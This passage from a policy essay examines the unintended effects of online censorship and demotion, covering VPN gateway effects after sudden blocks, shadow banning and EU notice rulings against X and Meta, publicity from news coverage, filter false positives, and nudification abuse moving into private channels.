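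Many of them had evidently just learned to get around the block. One VPN app rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among the most downloaded iPhone apps in China. Its new users could then reach everything else the government blocked. New Twitter accounts in the sample rose by more than 600% that day, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. The protests in Hong Kong probably don't explain the rise, because Twitter use didn't jump there. The newcomers first followed mostly entertainers and athletes, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users did.

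Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the better-known Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. Instagram lost nearly half its users in China, so the block worked as intended. But by a rough estimate, 8 to 16 million people got around it, most of them probably new to VPNs.

There is some evidence of Streisand effects elsewhere. *Censorship is Futile* (2014) found that searches for evasion tools spiked in Pakistan after the government blocked websites, and that in some cases censorship seemed to make the blocked content more popular. These findings are based on search volumes, though, and the controversy that led to a block could have raised interest on its own.

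Hobbs and Roberts expect gateway effects mainly when a block is sudden, the blocked service is hard to replace and people don't expect punishment for evading it. A nudification site is easy to replace, so most of its users would have little reason to learn about VPNs. A block on a popular general-purpose chatbot is more likely to have this effect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that searches about VPNs and use of Tor rose significantly when Italy's data protection authority suddenly banned ChatGPT in 2023.

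The Italian ban also affected people who had done nothing wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. For two business days, Italian developers affiliated with an organization were about half as likely to publish a software release, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as a 50% fall in output, which seems too strong, since the same developers' total activity on GitHub didn't fall significantly and unaffiliated developers showed no clear effect.

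For AI tools, the more worrying gateway may be a downloaded model. Someone who loses access to a website and learns to run an uncensored model at home has a tool that no company can switch off. Regular customers are the most likely to do this. The people who kept using Instagram after China blocked it had been getting more likes and comments than those who left, so they had more to lose.

One possible remedy is to tighten restrictions gradually. China slowed Google down for years before blocking it completely in 2014, and Hobbs and Roberts suggest that this may have weaned people off it without giving them a reason to get a VPN, though they didn't test that explanation. Gradual restrictions can still be broad, which matters because Britain's piracy blocks worked better when they covered many sites at once. Even a broad change can be hard to notice. A search engine could demote hundreds of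 sites in a week without most searchers noticing, whereas everyone who uses a popular app will notice if it stops working.

### Restrictions that nobody notices

Demotion provokes little resistance partly because people don't know it has happened. Roberts (2017) describes friction as a tax on information in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. In a survey of city residents in China, only half of internet users knew that the system for blocking foreign websites existed. Only about 3% to 5% of urban residents reported using a VPN. People who reach a blocked page may take it for a technical fault, while those who recognize censorship are often angry about it. In The Monkey Cage's interview *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018), Roberts includes rearranged search results among the methods that steer people without making the censorship obvious.

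People can't challenge a decision they don't know about. *An end to shadow banning* (Leerssen, 2023) explains why demotion is hard to detect. Someone whose post disappears can ask a friend to check, but if it only gets fewer views, they can't easily tell whether the platform demoted it, a rival became more popular or people lost interest. Platforms also use demotion for borderline material that doesn't clearly break their rules, so their least certain decisions get the least scrutiny.

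An automated rule against abuse material can hide arguments about how to fight it, as happened in a Dutch case. In 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic with about 20,000 followers on X, criticized a proposed EU law on child sexual abuse material for neglecting privacy. Other users then told him they were having trouble finding his account. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) reports that X first sent a general statement about its automated systems for detecting child exploitation, and that its lawyers confirmed only in January 2024 that his posts had triggered a restriction. By then X had decided that the content broke no rule, according to the English translation of the judgment from Global Freedom of Expression (2024). A rule against nudification could likewise hide a victim's campaign or a news report.

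The main remedy is to notify the people affected. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users specific reasons when they restrict the visibility of a post, and in July 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled that X had broken this rule. Mekić, the user who sued, won $1.87, his subscription fee for the period. In a Belgian case, a politician won €27,279 from Meta over undisclosed restrictions. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) reports that the court found Meta's use of automated decisions to impose the restrictions unlawful under data protection law.

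Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that platforms will have to explain themselves to trolls, who can use the explanation to avoid being caught again. People who promote nudification services could do the same. Leerssen accepts that notice could help spammers and criminals, but considers the danger mostly theoretical while so many platforms fail to give proper notice. The law also has exceptions for misleading commercial content and for law enforcement.

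Quiet friction conflicts less with accountability than it seems to, because notice goes to the person who published the material, while Roberts's findings are about the people looking for it. A search engine could tell a site's owner about a demotion, and publish the general rule behind it, without showing every searcher a banner. A commercial operator who watches the site's traffic would probably suspect a demotion anyway, but an innocent blogger might not, so secrecy could easily harm the blogger more than the operator.

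Some evidence suggests that being notified of decisions helps people challenge them. In 2018 YouTube began telling creators which of their videos it had barred from earning advertising money. Leerssen reports that creators then criticized inconsistent decisions, and some moved to other platforms or sources of income. This shows that notice made resistance possible, but not that YouTube's decisions became more accurate.

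### Publicity for the thing condemned

In 2021 an American news outlet published an investigation of pro-suicide websites that named one of them. *Internet Search Activity for Intentional Self-Harm Forums After a High-Profile News Publication* (Kelsall, Gimbrone and colleagues, 2024) compared Google searches for the named site with a forecast based on the previous six months of data. In the week of publication, searches were 842% above the forecast (interval 393% to 2,979%).

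Many of those searches may have come from worried parents and curious readers, but they less easily explain the lasting increase. Excluding the week of publication, searches for the site were about 90% higher over the next six months than over the six months before, with no sign of fading. The study had no comparison group and couldn't link the searches to suicidal behavior. Still, the result suggests that one article can undo much of the effect of demoting a site in search results, because someone who has learned the site's name no longer depends on a general search to find it.

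Court cases can have a similar effect. *We know where you are, what you are doing* (Ladegaard, 2018) uses daily sales data from two dark web drug markets over ten months, during which Silk Road's founder was convicted and sentenced to life in prison. Sales rose after the conviction, after the sentencing, and after periods of heavy media coverage. In an article from Boston College, Ladegaard suggests that the coverage made more people aware that such markets existed.

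How journalists and police describe the closure of a darknet market may also affect the use of Tor. Jardine, Cruz and Kissel (2022), in *Media coverage of darknet market closures*, coded 406 news stories and 47 press releases about police action against these markets. Some passages stressed arrests and punishment, while others described how to get access, what was for sale or how much money sellers made. American use of Tor tended to fall after coverage that focused relatively more on punishment and rise after coverage that focused relatively more on access, goods and earnings. Google searches about the dark web showed little connection with either. The stories covered only six police operations, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

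In 2019 journalists wrote about an early nudification app, which undressed women in photographs. In statements quoted by Fox News, its makers said they had expected "a few sales every month". Visitors overwhelmed their servers, and they soon withdrew the app. The publicity therefore helped end it, but also introduced the idea to a far larger audience.

More recent figures are suggestive at best:

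- **A frequently named website:** Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that one of the services most often cited in news coverage received 1.98 million visits in October 2025, more than twice its earlier monthly average. Visits to ten leading sites together had grown by only 4% in six months. Adverts or a change of web address could also explain the difference.
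- **Grok:** Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that its share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December 2025 to 17.8% in January 2026. Kantrowitz (2026) notes that downloads surged just as the news about undressed images broke. But Grok's share had been only 1.9% a year earlier, so it was already growing quickly, and most new users may have wanted it for something else.

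The simplest remedy is to leave out the tool's name, even if the tool has closed, because its successors can still use the name to attract users. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* found that suspected automated adverts on X often used the names of popular tools that no longer worked, to attract people searching for them.

When a report withholds a site's name, other researchers can't check its findings and the public can't press anyone to act. *From Celebrities to Anyone* names 4chan, which the researchers had considered anonymizing, to make policy discussion more concrete. It replaces the usernames of the people making the images with codes. Kelsall and colleagues left the suicide sites' names out of their article but offered the search terms on request, so other researchers can repeat the work without the article advertising the sites. A court filing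 usually has to identify its target, but the press release about it doesn't. The closest evidence that restraint works comes from Vienna, where subway suicides fell after journalists toned down their reports.

### Legitimate material caught by the same rules

A keyword rule meant to hide nudification sites can also hide pages that warn about them, because both use the same words. Those words also appear in sex education, legal advice and help for a girl whose classmates have made a fake nude of her. A rule against pages about jailbreaks could also hide the work of security researchers who report weaknesses so that developers can fix them. Leerssen notes that LGBTQ users and online sex workers have accused platforms of secretly demoting them. Outsiders can rarely check such claims, and the same secrecy makes error rates hard to find. People who don't know about a demotion don't appeal, so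 a low number of successful appeals may only mean that few people noticed.

When harmful pages are rare, even an accurate filter can demote more harmless pages than harmful ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a search engine checks a million pages, 1,000 of which offer nudification. If its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will demote 950 pages correctly and 9,990 by mistake, so 91% of the demotions will be wrong. A company should therefore publish the share of its demotions that were wrong, as well as the share of harmful pages it caught.

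Image editors present a different problem, because their store listings don't reveal which ones are harmful. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* quotes a typical listing that begins, "Want to make your friends laugh?" About a fifth of the face-swapping apps that Daffalla and colleagues tested blocked all attempts to make a nude, and many people may use the others only for jokes. Removing every app would therefore affect harmless users too. Giving developers a chance to add a filter first would let most of these users keep their apps.

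Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but they favor people with time and expertise. Mekić represented himself in court, which few people without legal training would attempt. Similarly, Roberts calls friction in China a regressive tax because educated and wealthier people find it easier to get around.

Independent audits can find mistakes that nobody has complained about. An auditor could have people review a random sample of 400 demoted pages. If 5% were mistakes, the true rate would probably be between 3% and 7%. Reviewing a second sample, of pages left alone, would show what the filter had missed. Outsiders can already test for complete delisting by running searches, but they usually need a company's own records to detect demotion. European law gives regulators, auditors and approved researchers some access to such data. Platforms' stated reasons also go into a public database, which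 *Beyond Removal* (2025) used to study how platforms reduce visibility. The database can show how often companies say they demote content, but not whether those decisions were right.

Support pages reduce the damage when a rule affects the wrong person. If a search for a nudification tool leads to instructions for getting an image removed, a victim who typed the same words finds something useful. In Kelsall and colleagues' study, Google showed the American suicide and crisis line as the first result for every term. The researchers think this may reduce harm but didn't measure whether anyone called. The Ahmia trial is better evidence that some searchers click on such links.

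### Abuse that moves out of sight

*From Celebrities to Anyone* counted requests on 4chan, which anyone can read, and used only material that was open without a login. If the people making those requests had moved to invitation-only groups, the study would have been impossible under that rule, and the number of public requests would have fallen to zero without any victim being safer.

Some restrictions seem to push people towards private channels. Hobbs and Roberts cite reports that Chinese bitcoin enthusiasts turned to Telegram after a crackdown on digital currencies and the messaging service WeChat in 2017. Telegram is already a major channel for nudification, and *It Takes a Forum* cites reporting by Bharadia and Down (2026) that millions of people had created deepfake nudes there. Many of them may have started on Telegram, so this doesn't show that restrictions elsewhere sent them there.

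When hiding tools pushes users to private groups or foreign sites, police lose evidence, as American investigators did after sex advertising moved abroad and onto messaging services. A woman may also never learn about a fake of her shared in a private group, so she can't report it or ask for its removal. On a public forum, a friend could see it and warn her.

However, the same obscurity means that fewer strangers see the picture. Leaving abuse in public view is also useful only if someone acts on it, and one large forum in Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's study apparently never did. Losing evidence may be acceptable for a site like that, but it is harder to justify when a platform still cooperates with the police and its users would move to one that doesn't.

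Part of the remedy is to collect information before the restriction begins. A platform can preserve records for investigators before it closes a group, and approved researchers can record the level of activity. Surveys of victims can detect some abuse wherever it happens, although they miss people who never discover the images. These measures don't make hidden groups visible again, but they make companies and regulators less likely to mistake the groups' disappearance for success.
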